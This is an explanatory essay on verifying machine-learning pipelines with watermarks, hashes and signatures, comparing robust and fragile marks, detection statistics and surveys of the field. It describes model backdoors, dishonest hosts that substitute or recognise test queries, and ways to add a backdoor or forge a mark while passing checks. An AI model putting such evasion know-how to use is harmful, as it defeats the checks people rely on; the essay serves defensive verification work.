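# Using watermarks to verify the integrity of machine-learning pipelines

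## Pipelines, integrity and watermarks explained

A watermark is information hidden in an object so that a person with the right key or tool can find it. Papermakers made the first ones in the early 13th century by adding thin wire patterns to their moulds, and by the 18th century watermarks helped protect currency against forgery, according to *SoK* (2024), a survey of marks for AI-generated content. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes digital watermarks from metadata because they are part of the content itself, in the pixels or the words, and not in a separate field. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) traces the marking of machine-learning models to 2017, when the aim was to recognise stolen copies. A different aim emerged in 2019, according to the survey,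 which was to show that nobody had tampered with a model since its makers approved it. Anyone who relies on a system that other companies built and run may want such a check.

### From data to output

A machine-learning model is a large set of numbers, its weights, with a recipe for computing an answer from an input. A hospital that wants a model to flag possible pneumonia on chest X-rays might buy a dataset of labelled scans from a supplier (data collection). A contractor runs a program that adjusts the weights to make the model's answers match the labels (training), perhaps continues on a smaller batch of the hospital's own scans (fine-tuning), and measures the model's errors on scans it held back (evaluation). The contractor then hands over the file of weights (release). A hosting company loads the file and answers the hospital's requests over the internet (serving), and each answer (output)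 goes into a patient's record.

Other sources divide the sequence differently. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, uses six stages, from planning to monitoring. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a supply chain of dataset providers, model providers, users and "hubs", the websites that store datasets and models for download. The exact divisions matter less than the hand-overs. At each hand-over, the hospital's verifier, the person who must accept or refuse what arrives, faces a question that inspecting it will not settle.

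*Is this the approved data?* Some datasets consist of links to files on other people's websites. Gan and Ghodsi recount that anyone who acquires an expired domain name on such a list can change what the next buyer of the dataset downloads. According to NSA guidance, bad data can also compromise later models built on the one trained with it.

*Was training done as agreed?* The contractor might skip some of the data, stop early or add something. One of its staff could also sabotage the model, as an intern at ByteDance did to the company's internal models. Of the possible additions, security researchers worry most about a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature. In the standard example, a road-sign classifier works normally but labels a stop sign "speed limit" when the sign has a small pattern on it. A pneumonia model with a backdoor could easily pass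 the hospital's evaluation, because none of the test scans would contain the chosen feature.

*Are these the released weights?* Someone could swap the file in transit, on a compromised hub or on the recipient's own disk.

A customer may want to check that the approved model is the one answering, because the hosting company can save money by substituting a cheaper one. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) cites a compression method that shrank a well-known image classifier 49-fold with a 0.33% loss in accuracy, which a customer would hardly notice from the answers. A host can also substitute the model on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on auditing hosted language models, treats a small share of substituted answers as the hard case, because the provider saves money while most responses stay genuine.

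*Is this output unaltered?* Between the model's answer and the patient's record there may be several more programs, and people with editing rights.

### Integrity, provenance and ownership

All five are questions about integrity. NIST's *integrity* glossary entry collects about two dozen definitions. The one from the US health-privacy rules suits a hospital best, and it says that data "have not been altered or destroyed in an unauthorized manner". Under this definition, compressing the model is not a breach if the contract lets the host do it, so the verifier needs a list of permitted changes to interpret any test. Integrity in this sense applies to data, a model or a process, such as a training run that followed its specification. It is separate from quality, since an intact model can still be wrong about pneumonia. *SoK* (2021), a survey of machine-learning governance, similarly separates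 checking that a computation ran correctly from having confidence in the prediction.

NIST's *provenance* entry describes a chronology of a system's origin, ownership, location and changes, and W3C's *PROV-DM*, a web standard for recording such histories, includes the people and activities that produced a thing. Provenance is distinct from integrity, since a dataset with flawless provenance records may have been corrupted by a disk error, while an anonymous download may match the approved file bit for bit. Official usage blurs this distinction, as the definition of data integrity used in the NSA guidance includes provenance.

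Ownership concerns who holds the rights. A watermark that proves the contractor built the model would help the contractor in court against a customer who resold it, but the hospital would learn little from it about what the host did to the weights afterwards. The word "integrity" can also have a different meaning in the ownership literature. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) lists it among the requirements for a watermark and uses it to mean a low rate of false accusations.

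### Hashes and signatures

In computer security, the standard tool for checking a file's integrity is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. Finding two files with the same digest is practically impossible, so if the hospital has the approved file's digest from a source it trusts, it can compute the digest of the file that arrived and compare the two. A digital signature also shows who approved the file. The contractor signs the digest with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this contractor vouched for this exact file. Hashing adds a modest delay. Gan and Ghodsi report that it takes up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion weights, which is small by present standards.

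A hash doesn't help the hospital at the serving stage, because the hospital only sends a scan and gets an answer, and cannot read the model file. It could ask the host for the digest, but He and colleagues point out that a dishonest host may report a false one. The host could keep the genuine file on disk, hash that, and answer requests with a model that is cheaper to run. Hashes also don't distinguish changes that affect the model from changes that don't. Gao and colleagues give the example of editing a comment in a model file, which changes the digest but not what the model does. Watermarks are attractive for both problems because they are embedded in the object itself, and some can be detected from the answers alone.

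### The parts of a watermarking scheme

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, define a scheme for marking models as three algorithms:

- *KeyGen* produces a secret marking key and a public verification key.
- *Mark* takes a model and the marking key and returns a marked model.
- *Verify* takes both keys and a model and returns 1 or 0, for mark present or absent.

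In this construction, the secret is a trigger set. The contractor picks perhaps a hundred abstract pictures unrelated to X-rays, gives each an arbitrary label, and trains the model to return those labels. The verification key consists of commitments, which are published values that fix the pictures and labels in advance without revealing them. To verify the watermark, the contractor opens the commitments and someone runs the pictures through the model to check whether it returns the committed labels.

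Adi and colleagues require an honestly marked model to pass verification, and they set four further conditions. The mark must leave the model about as accurate as before. An attacker who knows the method must be unable to remove the mark and keep the accuracy. An attacker who has only the verification key must be unable to pass as the owner. Nobody may be able to prepare keys in advance that pass verification on models they have never seen. The conditions cover only attackers with limited computing time, because somebody with enough data and hardware can always train a fresh model without the mark. They suit proof of ownership, but none of them requires *Verify* to return 0 after someone has tampered with the model, and the condition on removal requires the mark to survive an attacker's changes that preserve accuracy.

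Schemes for watermarking data and outputs have the same three parts. In output schemes, the key may influence the choice of words or pixels. A zero-bit mark is either present or absent, while a multi-bit mark carries a message, such as a serial number for each customer's copy.

### Marks that survive and marks that break

What a mark should do when its carrier changes depends on the job.

| Type of mark | After a permitted change, such as agreed compression | After a forbidden change, such as a backdoor |
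|---|---|---|
| Robust | Still detectable | Still detectable |
| Semi-fragile | Still detectable | Breaks |
| Fragile | Breaks | Breaks |

These are design goals, and real marks don't fully meet them in borderline cases. Robust marks are used to prove ownership and fragile marks to detect tampering. *Robust Watermarking on Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (2025) makes the same distinction outside neural networks, for models that consist of many small decision trees. A hospital that lets its host compress the model would want a semi-fragile mark, which *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) describes as resistant to unintentional damage and sensitive to malicious changes. Intent can't be determined from the weights, so in practice a designer has to list which operations count as harmless. According to Gao and colleagues, a 2024 scheme was the first semi-fragile watermark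 for models. It tolerates pruning, the deletion of weights that matter little, and detects backdoors, but they note that its settings are hard to choose across different situations.

A fingerprint is an identifying feature, or a set of queries with their expected answers. Many fingerprints require no change to the model. The verifier searches for inputs on which the model is almost undecided, so that a slight change in the weights changes its answer. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer to say that a fragile mark is "generated" rather than embedded, and they classify such fingerprints as fragile watermarks. Other researchers train fingerprints into the model, so the term can refer to either kind.

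Apart from durability, watermarks differ in the access needed to check them. A white-box check requires reading the model's weights, while a black-box check requires only sending inputs and examining the answers, which is all the hospital can do once the host runs the model. Creating a mark can require different access from checking it, so the hospital might use the weights to prepare queries before release and send them later through the host's ordinary interface.

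### Detection as a statistical test

Suppose the contractor's trigger set has 20 pictures, and a fair coin flip decided whether each picture's secret label was "pneumonia" or "clear". The verifier runs a model on the pictures and counts how many of its answers match the secret labels. A model unrelated to the secret labels will match about 10. If this model matches 15, the verifier needs to work out how likely that many matches would be by chance.

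The null hypothesis is the dull explanation, that the model carries no such mark. Under it each match is a coin flip, and the p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For 15 or more matches out of 20 it is

p = [C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2^20 = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021,

where C(20,15) is the number of ways to choose 15 pictures out of 20. So an unrelated model would do this well about once in 48 tries.

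The verifier sets a threshold beforehand for how many matches count as evidence of the mark. With a threshold of 15, the false-positive rate (how often the test finds a mark that is not there) is 2.1%. Suppose fine-tuning has weakened the mark, so that a marked model gives each secret answer with probability 0.9. The detection rate is then 98.9%, the probability that the model reaches at least 15 matches. If the verifier wants a false-positive rate of one in a million, all 20 answers must match, and the detection rate drops to 0.9^20, or about 12%. Using more pictures makes it easier to keep false positives low and detection high. With 100 pictures, a threshold of 74 matches gives a false-positive rate below one in a million, and the weakened model falls below 74 only about once in a million tests.

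The more objects a watermark test screens, the lower its false-positive rate needs to be. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) gives the example of a social network with billions of uploads a day, where a false-positive rate of one in a thousand means millions of false detections daily. For the same reason, a p-value of 0.021 does not mean there is a 2.1% chance that the model is unmarked. If a verifier screened 1,000 unmarked models and one marked model at that threshold, about 21 of the roughly 22 positives would be false.

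A coin flip chose each label in the example, so any model that is independent of the list matches each label with probability one half, whatever answers it tends to give. If the contractor had written "clear" on every picture instead, an unmarked model that answers "clear" to anything odd would have scored 20 out of 20. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025), on marks for generated images, makes the related point that one can calculate a false-alarm probability for a fixed key and random content, or for a key drawn at random. It also examines how well each approach suits a given scheme.

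The main advantage of a watermark over a detector that looks for natural traces is that the watermark's false-alarm rate can be calculated rather than measured. Measuring small rates is slow. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark for images, audio and video, needs 3,688 independent unmarked sources without a single false alarm to establish a rate below one in a thousand by observation alone. If the true rate were one in a thousand, a clean run of that length would still happen about 2.5% of the time. The benchmark's calculated thresholds go down to one in a million, assuming that unmarked content yields independent fair bits. It sensibly checks this assumption against the matches it observes, since the calculated rate is only as reliable as the assumption.

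When the verifier looks for tampering, the null hypothesis becomes that the model is unaltered, and a false positive means accusing an honest host. Honest hosts also differ in how they run the same model, so the null hypothesis covers a range of acceptable behaviours. *API-TAIL* requires a false-alarm rate of at most 0.10 for every honest provider in its evaluation. At that ceiling, a hospital that ran such a test every day could accuse an honest host about 36 times a year.

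## What a detected or missing watermark tells a verifier

A threshold determines when the verifier should call a result positive, but what the verifier should conclude from that result depends on the type of mark. Finding a robust mark supports a different claim from finding a fragile mark intact, even though both look like a pass.

| Result | What the verifier can conclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
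| Robust mark found | The object shares an origin with the marked one | Whether it is the same as the approved version |
| Robust mark missing | The object has another origin, or something erased the mark | Which of these happened, and whether anyone intended it |
| Fragile mark intact | No change of the kinds this mark reacts to | Every other kind of change |
| Fragile mark broken | The object differs from the one that carried the intact mark | What changed, who changed it and whether they had permission |

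### Reading the four results

Designers of robust marks aim only to show common origin. *LineageMark* (2026), a scheme for models that pass through many hands, aims to keep each contributor's mark verifiable after later contributors fine-tune the model, prune it, store its weights at lower precision (quantisation) or add their own marks. If the hospital finds the contractor's mark in its pneumonia model, the model very probably descends from the contractor's, but so do many models that the hospital would refuse.

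Being the same model is a much stronger property. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, write down a version of it for hosted language models:

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε for every request x in the customer's workload.

M* is the model in the contract, S is whatever actually answers, D measures how far apart their answer distributions are, and ε is the tolerance. The design of a robust watermark does not limit D. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) similarly distinguishes whether a model belongs to a marked set, which watermarking addresses, from whether one named model has drifted since the audit, which an auditor needs to know.

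C2PA, a standard for attaching signed histories to images, video and other files, already requires this distinction. Its "hard" bindings are hashes that show whether a file has been modified, and its "soft" bindings are watermarks or fingerprints that help people recognise altered copies. Under the standard, "a soft binding shall not be used as a hard binding".

A missing robust mark is harder to interpret, and its meaning depends heavily on what the verifier already knows. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, call an absent mark inconclusive outside the services that take part in a marking scheme. If the hospital detected the mark in the approved file, it can narrow a missing mark down to three explanations: a different model, a change large enough to erase the mark, or a faulty test.

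Ordinary changes to a model can weaken its watermark or make it undetectable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evaluations in which quantisation, fine-tuning, pruning or merging with another model made marks in language models undetectable. *OpenStamp* (2026) fine-tuned marked copies of Llama-2-7B, an older language model, on about 60 million tokens (word fragments) of web text. All four marks in the comparison weakened, including one called "Unremovable". The test itself can also be faulty. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* found that some detectors read different bits on two types of processor because the two converted colours differently.

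An intact fragile mark is evidence only against the kinds of change that the mark reacts to. *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (2023) describes two earlier schemes that hide marks in a model's weights and detect modifications to the layer that carries the mark, so an intact mark gives no assurance about the other layers. According to Gao and colleagues, one of the two schemes misses some tampering even with full access to the weights. They also report that researchers usually measure sensitivity by fine-tuning, pruning, quantising or backdooring a model and counting how often the mark reacts. A high score applies only to those changes, made the way the researchers made them.

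A broken fragile watermark is good evidence that something has changed, but poor evidence of wrongdoing, because hosts change their systems all the time. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent OpenAI's service one fixed prompt and recorded the label that OpenAI returned to identify the configuration behind each answer. Each of the six model names they tested produced between 37 and 223 different labels. The labels are not watermarks, and a new label need not mean a new answer, but a watermark that reacted to every such change would nearly always be broken even if the host were honest.

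### Three premises behind a pass

To get from a passed test to "this is the approved model, unchanged", the verifier needs three premises:

- Nobody can move the mark to another object.
- Somebody fixed the key and the expected result beforehand, when the hospital approved the model.
- The change that worries the verifier would disturb the mark.

Someone who can choose the key after seeing a model can search for one that makes almost any model appear watermarked. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) tested this on watermarks in the weights of image classifiers. The researchers invented a mark and, without changing the model, adjusted the key until the model appeared to carry the mark. Under two schemes, the match was 100%. The paper's own scheme requires the mark to be a cryptographic hash of the key, which prevents anyone from working gradually towards a chosen mark. Random attempts against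 that scheme matched about 49% of the bits, which is what chance would produce.

Someone can falsely claim to own a model by writing a trigger set to suit it. A contractor could deceive the hospital in the same way, by delivering the wrong model and then writing a trigger set to match. The commitments in the scheme by Adi and colleagues guard against this if the hospital has held them since the day it approved the model.

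The verifier also needs to decide in advance which message to expect. In the soft-bindings benchmark, the error-correcting detector for TrustMark, an open image watermark, reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version. The benchmark recommends testing for the one message the verifier expects instead of accepting any message that decodes.

### A model corrupted before marking

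Suppose someone on the contractor's staff plants a backdoor in March, the contractor marks the model in April and the hospital tests it in May. The test can find the robust mark present, the fragile mark intact and the digest matching. The verifier then correctly concludes that the model has not changed since April, but the hospital still installs a model with a backdoor because the backdoor was planted before the model was marked.

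A better watermark will not fix this, because the test compares the model with a bad reference. Evaluating the model before marking it helps only with faults that the evaluators can find.

Signatures have the same limit, since a valid signature doesn't show that a record is true or complete. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, generated 500 images with an AI model, watermarked each to record its synthetic origin, and then signed a C2PA history that mentioned only an edit in a photo editor. The signatures were valid even though the history left out the AI generation.

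The watermark revealed the false history, and a check of both the watermark and the signature classified all 3,500 test images correctly. This worked because the watermark was added before the signature. A hospital can similarly ask for watermarks or signed records from earlier in the pipeline, such as on the training scans. Each one extends the guarantee further back, but the guarantee can't cover anything that happened before the earliest one.

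### A model altered with its mark in place

Detecting a watermark doesn't rule out a change to the pipeline if the mark can survive that change. Robust watermarks normally do survive, and their developers publish the evidence as a success.

*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* took watermarked image classifiers, replaced the final layer and retrained all the weights for a different task, for example from sorting pictures into 100 categories to sorting other pictures into 10. Across four watermarking schemes, two model designs and four pairs of tasks, between 92% and 100% of the watermark's bits still matched. The paper's threshold for confirming ownership is 88.28%, or 226 of 256 bits, so every one of these models would have passed. Another experiment set a growing share of the weights in the watermarked layer to zero. Under the paper's own scheme, the classifier's performance steadily declined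 while the watermark stayed almost perfectly readable. This durability helps an owner prove the model is theirs, but a hospital that used the watermark to check the model's integrity would accept a damaged one.

*On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) tested something closer to deliberate tampering. It marked a classifier by training it to give chosen answers to a secret set of inputs, called a trigger set, then trained in a second set to imitate a thief adding his own mark. Both marks then verified at 100%. A backdoor is much the same thing as a trigger set, because it too is made by training a model to give chosen answers to chosen inputs. The experiment therefore also shows that someone can add something very like a backdoor to a marked model without disturbing the mark. Boenisch likewise notes that old and new marks can coexist in one model.

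Fragile marks are designed to prevent this and do better, but only for changes that affect the mark. If the mark is a set of test inputs, a backdoor that doesn't change the model's answers on those inputs will go undetected.

### A mark copied onto something else

*Watermark copy attack* (Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel, 2000) showed that a detected watermark does not prove an image is authentic, because a genuine mark can be copied from another image. Most earlier attacks had tried to destroy or hide a watermark. The copy attack estimates the mark in one image by filtering, adapts the estimate to a second image and inserts it there. It needs neither the key nor knowledge of the marking method, and it worked very well on commercial and non-commercial schemes.

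Forgery remains a problem for later watermarks. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) tested a newer forgery method against several watermarks for AI-generated images, giving the forger a single marked image. The forgeries looked marked to the detectors, which separated them from unmarked images with an AUC of nearly 1.0. This means that a randomly chosen forgery almost always scored higher than a randomly chosen unmarked image. The paper also proposes a scheme that resists the attack in its own tests.

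Putting a digital signature inside a watermark doesn't by itself prevent someone from copying the watermark to other content. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026) hides a signed message in video, and its verifier never accepted the wrong public key in 33 combinations of clips and attacks. But according to the paper, the signature covers the bytes of the message and not the surrounding pixels, so a copy attack could transfer a valid signature to footage the signer never saw.

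Making a watermark depend on the content that carries it helps against forgery. *MetaSeal* (2025) observes that marks which ignore an image's content are especially easy to transfer, and proposes cryptographic marks computed from that content. *Attack-Resilient Multi-Bit Image Watermarking Framework via Latent Coordinate Sign Clamping* (2026) adds a 16-bit summary of the picture to a 32-bit user number, and the verifier compares the summary with the picture at hand. One version caught 441 of 500 forgeries, missing about 12%. The scheme is most robust when it carries the user number alone. I expect any scheme of this kind to lose some robustness, because the summary has to stay the same when somebody compresses the picture but change when somebody swaps it, which is the same problem semi-fragile watermarks face.

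Watermarks in models can also be copied. Boenisch lists three ways to forge a mark, one of which is to recover the owner's mark and claim it. This works when nothing ties the mark to the owner. Once the contractor has revealed a trigger set's pictures and labels at the first check, anyone who saw them could train another model to give the same answers. The hospital therefore needs unused trigger pictures for each check, with commitments made at the time of approval.

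### A robust mark as an integrity check

In *Deep Learning model integrity checking mechanism using watermarking technique*, Hoque, Riya and Sun (2023) propose the use of watermarks that these cases call into question. Their models monitor water plants and power grids and keep learning from new data. Every update changes the model's digest, and they consider rehashing the model each time too burdensome. Hashing takes little computation compared with training, though, and it is harder to settle who vouches for the new digest. They want a mark that survives the updates, so that the operator can keep checking for it.

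The procedure has three steps:

1. The owner trains the model normally.
2. The owner generates random inputs with random labels and trains the model further on these together with the original data. From the inputs that the model labelled "wrongly" before this step and "correctly" after it, the owner draws a key set at random.
3. A verifier later runs the key set through the model and counts the matches. A model that never learned these labels should do badly.

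The results come from a model that classifies water as drinkable or not:

| Key length | Accuracy on the water task | Score of an unmarked model on the key set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67.12% | 83.99% |
| 20 | 68.71% | 78.01% |
| 50 | 65.34% | 65.99% |
| 100 | 61.06% | 63.01% |

Guessing at random between the two possible labels would score 50%, but an unmarked model scored 84% on the short key. That figure is presumably an average over several runs, since ten questions allow only multiples of 10%. If each answer matched independently with that probability, an unmarked model would get all ten right about 17% of the time (0.84^10), so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of the mark. A key of 100 questions lowers the unmarked score to 63%, but it also lowers accuracy on the water task by six percentage points. Because 63% is still above chance, a verifier who assumed random guessing would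 underestimate the false-positive rate.

The larger gap is that Hoque and colleagues report no test on a tampered model. Their table shows how an unmarked model performs, which bears on whether a verifier would notice that the whole model had been replaced. But it gives no score on the key set for the marked model, so there is no detection rate even for that case. The abstract says the check still works after further training, but the paper gives no figures for a marked model that has been trained further. *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* (2024) does test tampered models. It modifies image models in three ways and compares how a fragile watermark and two robust ones respond.

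Even with better figures, a detected watermark would not be good evidence that a model is unchanged. A result is evidence of "no change" only to the extent that it is more likely without a change than with one. The owner wants the watermark to survive training on new data. An attacker who trains the model on poisoned data does the same thing with different examples, so a watermark that survives the owner's update will probably survive the attacker's.

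### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Let p be the share of models that someone has tampered with, d the rate at which the test detects tampering, and f the rate of false alarms on untouched models. The probability that a model is tampered with, given that it passed, is

P(tampered | pass) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Take p = 10%, d = 99% and f = 1%. Then

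0.10 × 0.01 / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 0.001 / 0.892 ≈ 0.1%.

A pass has cut the risk from one in ten to about one in 900. Now suppose that the adversary knows roughly how the test works and chooses changes that it tends to miss, or is a dishonest host that recognises the test queries, and detection falls to 20%:

0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 0.080 / 0.971 ≈ 8%.

The verifier sees the same pass in both situations, but in the second it barely changes the estimated risk of tampering. Suppose a robust mark survives 99% of tampering and is readable in 99% of untouched models. Then d and f are both 1%, and the formula gives exactly the 10% risk that the verifier started with.

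Alarms are somewhat more reliable. About 92% of them are genuine in the first situation and 69% in the second. Both shares would fall if fewer than one in ten cases involved tampering.

Repeating the same queries does not make up for weak detection, because the results are not independent. If a change leaves the model's answers to those queries intact, it will do so every time, and the risk will stay near 8% however often the hospital repeats the test. Ten independent tests, each with a 20% chance of catching the change, would together catch it 89% of the time, and passing all ten would bring the risk down to 1.3%. However, about one honest host in ten would fail at least one of them.

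## What the surveys of watermarking compare and leave out

To apply Bayes' rule, the hospital can consult surveys of watermarking for the detection rate and false-alarm rate of the scheme it is considering. Most surveys compare schemes by how well they show who owns a model or where content came from. Schemes score higher when their marks survive change, so a verifier who wants to detect tampering can easily choose the wrong scheme from these scores.

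### Ownership, origin and alteration

Boenisch reviews watermarks in neural-network classifiers, used to test whether a suspect model is a stolen copy of the owner's. The review describes schemes along five dimensions: how the owner embeds the mark, what access to the model is needed to check it, whether it carries a message, whether it proves who the owner is, and whether each copy has its own mark. Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, categorise 36 approaches with the same purpose and also cover access controls that make a model useless to anyone without permission. They consider ownership checks a weak form of protection, because the owner must already know or suspect that somebody is misusing the model.

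Three of the surveys have "SoK" in their titles, for "systematisation of knowledge". *SoK: Dataset Copyright Auditing in Machine Learning Systems* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers marks and natural traces in datasets. In its scenario, an owner publishes or sells a dataset, somebody trains a model on it without permission, and the owner tests the model for signs of the data. Zhao and colleagues, whose *SoK* on AI-generated content supplied the history of papermakers' marks, ask whether a text, image or recording came from a marked model. In *SoK: Are Watermarks in LLMs Ready for Deployment?*, Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025) study marks in the text that large language models (LLMs) produce. They worry that a competitor will collect a model's answers and train a cheaper imitation on them.

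Later surveys have a wider scope but similar aims. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, compare eight earlier surveys by topic, and tampering is not one of the topics. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) classifies watermarking under ownership verification. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, cover datasets, models and generated content, and name two tasks, protecting assets and tracing provenance. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, consider marked text after it leaves the model. They begin by asking how to track both the source and the integrity of machine-generated content, but their framework measures only whether a mark survives editing.

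Gao and colleagues wrote the only survey in this group that is about alteration. They want to test whether the model in use is still the one its developer approved.

### Thieves and tamperers

The surveys also differ in the attacker they assume. Lederer and colleagues describe two kinds of theft. In one, a customer obtains the model legally and redistributes it against the licence. In the other, an attacker who can only send queries trains an imitation on the model's answers. Both thieves want a model that works as well as the original and that the owner can't identify. The attacks they catalogue serve this aim by finding, overwriting or removing the mark, or by disabling the check.

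By contrast, someone who tampers with the hospital's model, such as an employee who plants a backdoor, wants the mark to stay readable, because the altered model is then more likely to pass verification. Gao and colleagues consider this kind of attacker, including a dishonest cloud provider.

This difference affects the scores. Liu and colleagues propose a common measure of robustness:

RC = (number of changes after which TPR ≥ a and FPR ≤ b) / (number of changes tested).

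TPR is the detection rate for valid claims, FPR the false-positive rate, and a and b are limits chosen in advance. One version of the score covers benign changes, such as fine-tuning and compression, and another covers attacks. A fragile mark that broke after every change would score zero on both, even if the hospital had forbidden all of those changes and wanted to know about them. The attacks on Liu and colleagues' list are attempts to remove, forge or evade a mark. Neither list includes an employee who adds a backdoor and leaves the mark alone, so even a perfect score does not cover that case. To score an integrity check, a tester would have to sort the changes into permitted and forbidden ones and count how often the mark passes in each group.

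Forgery is a concern for both kinds of verifier. Zhao and colleagues explain that a robust detector can't also be strictly unforgeable, because someone can change a few words of a genuine output to make it harmful, and the detector will still attribute the result to the model. They propose running two separate tests on the same mark. *Detect* tolerates edits, which suits a platform looking for AI-generated content. *Attribute* accepts only an exact match with something the marked model produced, and a design based on digital signatures lets outsiders run this test without enabling them to forge. The hospital needs *Attribute* to check whether somebody edited a report on its way to the patient's record.

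### Requirements and their names

The surveys define some terms differently, so a verifier has to check the definitions before comparing their lists of requirements. Boenisch uses "reliability" to mean that a check rarely misses a marked model. Xu and colleagues use it to mean that unrelated models should not produce a matching signature, which is closer to the opposite error. Liu and colleagues reserve "fingerprint" for natural features, while Xu and colleagues also apply it to embedded marks. Lederer and colleagues use it for a mark that shows which customer received a copy.

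Boenisch lists eight requirements for a watermark: it should rarely be missed, rarely lead to a false accusation, preserve the model's accuracy, resist removal, have room for a message, stay secret, take little computation to embed and check, and work with any dataset or algorithm. Zhao and colleagues want output quality, accurate detection, robustness, resistance to forgery and efficiency. Du and colleagues examine whether an infringer could spot the marked samples and whether the evidence survives data preparation, training and deployment. All three surveys include some form of robustness.

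Gao and colleagues replace it with sensitivity, which is how well the mark reacts to even slight changes. Their other criteria are efficiency, the marked model's accuracy and, mainly for marks stored in the weights, the ability to locate and repair tampering. They do not include a false-alarm rate. This matters little for an image classifier that always gives the same answer to the same picture, because an untouched model will hardly ever fail the check. But a hosted language model whose output is partly random could fail even if nobody had altered it, and the hospital would then need to know the false-alarm rate.

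### Coverage by pipeline stage

For each survey and pipeline stage, the table gives the claim that the survey's methods test about that stage. It omits topics that a survey mentions only in passing.

| Survey | Data collection | Training | Evaluation | Release | Serving | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boenisch | – | – | – | Ownership | Ownership | – |
| Lederer and colleagues | – | – | – | Ownership | Ownership | – |
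| Gao and colleagues | – | – | – | Alteration | Alteration | – |
| Du and colleagues | – | Use of data | – | – | – | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | Origin, exact match |
| Dang and colleagues | – | Use of outputs | – | – | – | Origin |
| Xu and colleagues | – | – | – | Ownership | Ownership | Origin |
| Liu and colleagues | – | Use of data | – | Ownership, origin | Ownership, origin | Origin |
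| Phan and colleagues | – | Use of outputs | – | – | – | Origin |

Eight of the nine surveys are organised around ownership or origin. Du and colleagues mark datasets, but the data-collection column is still empty because the test comes later and concerns the model. That test can show that somebody trained on the data, but not that the dataset reached the contractor unaltered. The evaluation column is also empty. None of the surveys has a category for checking that the contractor measured errors on the agreed scans, or that the reported score belongs to the delivered model.

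Under training, the surveys cover only which data or outputs went in, not whether the contractor followed the agreed recipe. Fine-tuning has no column of its own because nobody treats it as a step to verify. The ownership surveys expect a watermark to withstand it, while Gao and colleagues count it among the changes a watermark should detect.

### Fragile marks sorted by access

Gao and colleagues classify 20 fragile watermarking schemes by whether creating the mark requires the model's weights and whether checking it does.

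- Ten need the weights to create the mark but only queries to check it.
- Seven need the weights both times.
- Three need only queries both times.
- None creates a mark from queries and checks it in the weights.

Gao and colleagues attribute the empty group to the limits on creating marks without the weights, combined with the demands of a white-box check. Demand for such a scheme is probably low too, since a verifier who can read the weights could usually compare a hash instead. The same objection applies to the seven schemes that need the weights both to create the mark and to check it, and Gao and colleagues accept that these need a better comparison with cryptographic methods. The main advantage of these seven schemes is extra functions, such as showing which block of weights somebody changed.

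The group of ten schemes suits a hospital whose contractor prepares the test before release and whose host then allows only queries. The group of three would suit a hospital whose contractor refuses to show it the weights at all. Those three schemes train a second network to produce inputs near the model's decision boundary. Gao and colleagues report that it can be hard to train this network or to keep its outputs near that boundary.

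Gao and colleagues also found that researchers measure sensitivity in different ways. Some repeat the tampering many times and count how often the check detects it. Others tamper once and count how many test inputs get a different answer. The two methods can give very different figures for the same scheme. Suppose tampering changes the answer to each test input with probability 0.3. The second method would give a sensitivity of about 30%. If the check used ten inputs, the changes were independent and a single changed answer raised the alarm, the first method would give 97% (1 − 0.7^10). They therefore called for a benchmark that would test all schemes under the same conditions.

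Their other complaint was that existing work focused mainly on image classifiers. There were already exceptions. *Robust Watermarking on Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* cites a 2022 fragile mark for tree-based models, and the fragile mark for image transformation networks also dates from 2024. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to generated text, putting a robust signal and a fragile one into each token that a language model generates. The two signals have independent keys and depend on different stretches of the surrounding text, so an edit that breaks the fragile signal can leave the robust one readable. A detector that scores both can return "Intact", "Tampered" or "No-Watermark". In tests with two language models and two sets of prompts, the scheme had the highest tamper-detection rate of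 the methods compared. Because it marks the text and not the model, it would show that somebody had edited a report but not that the host had altered the weights.

Progress on a benchmark is less evident. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues were still calling for shared benchmarks across datasets, models and content, and the robustness measure they propose would not suit fragile marks.

### Measurements of readiness

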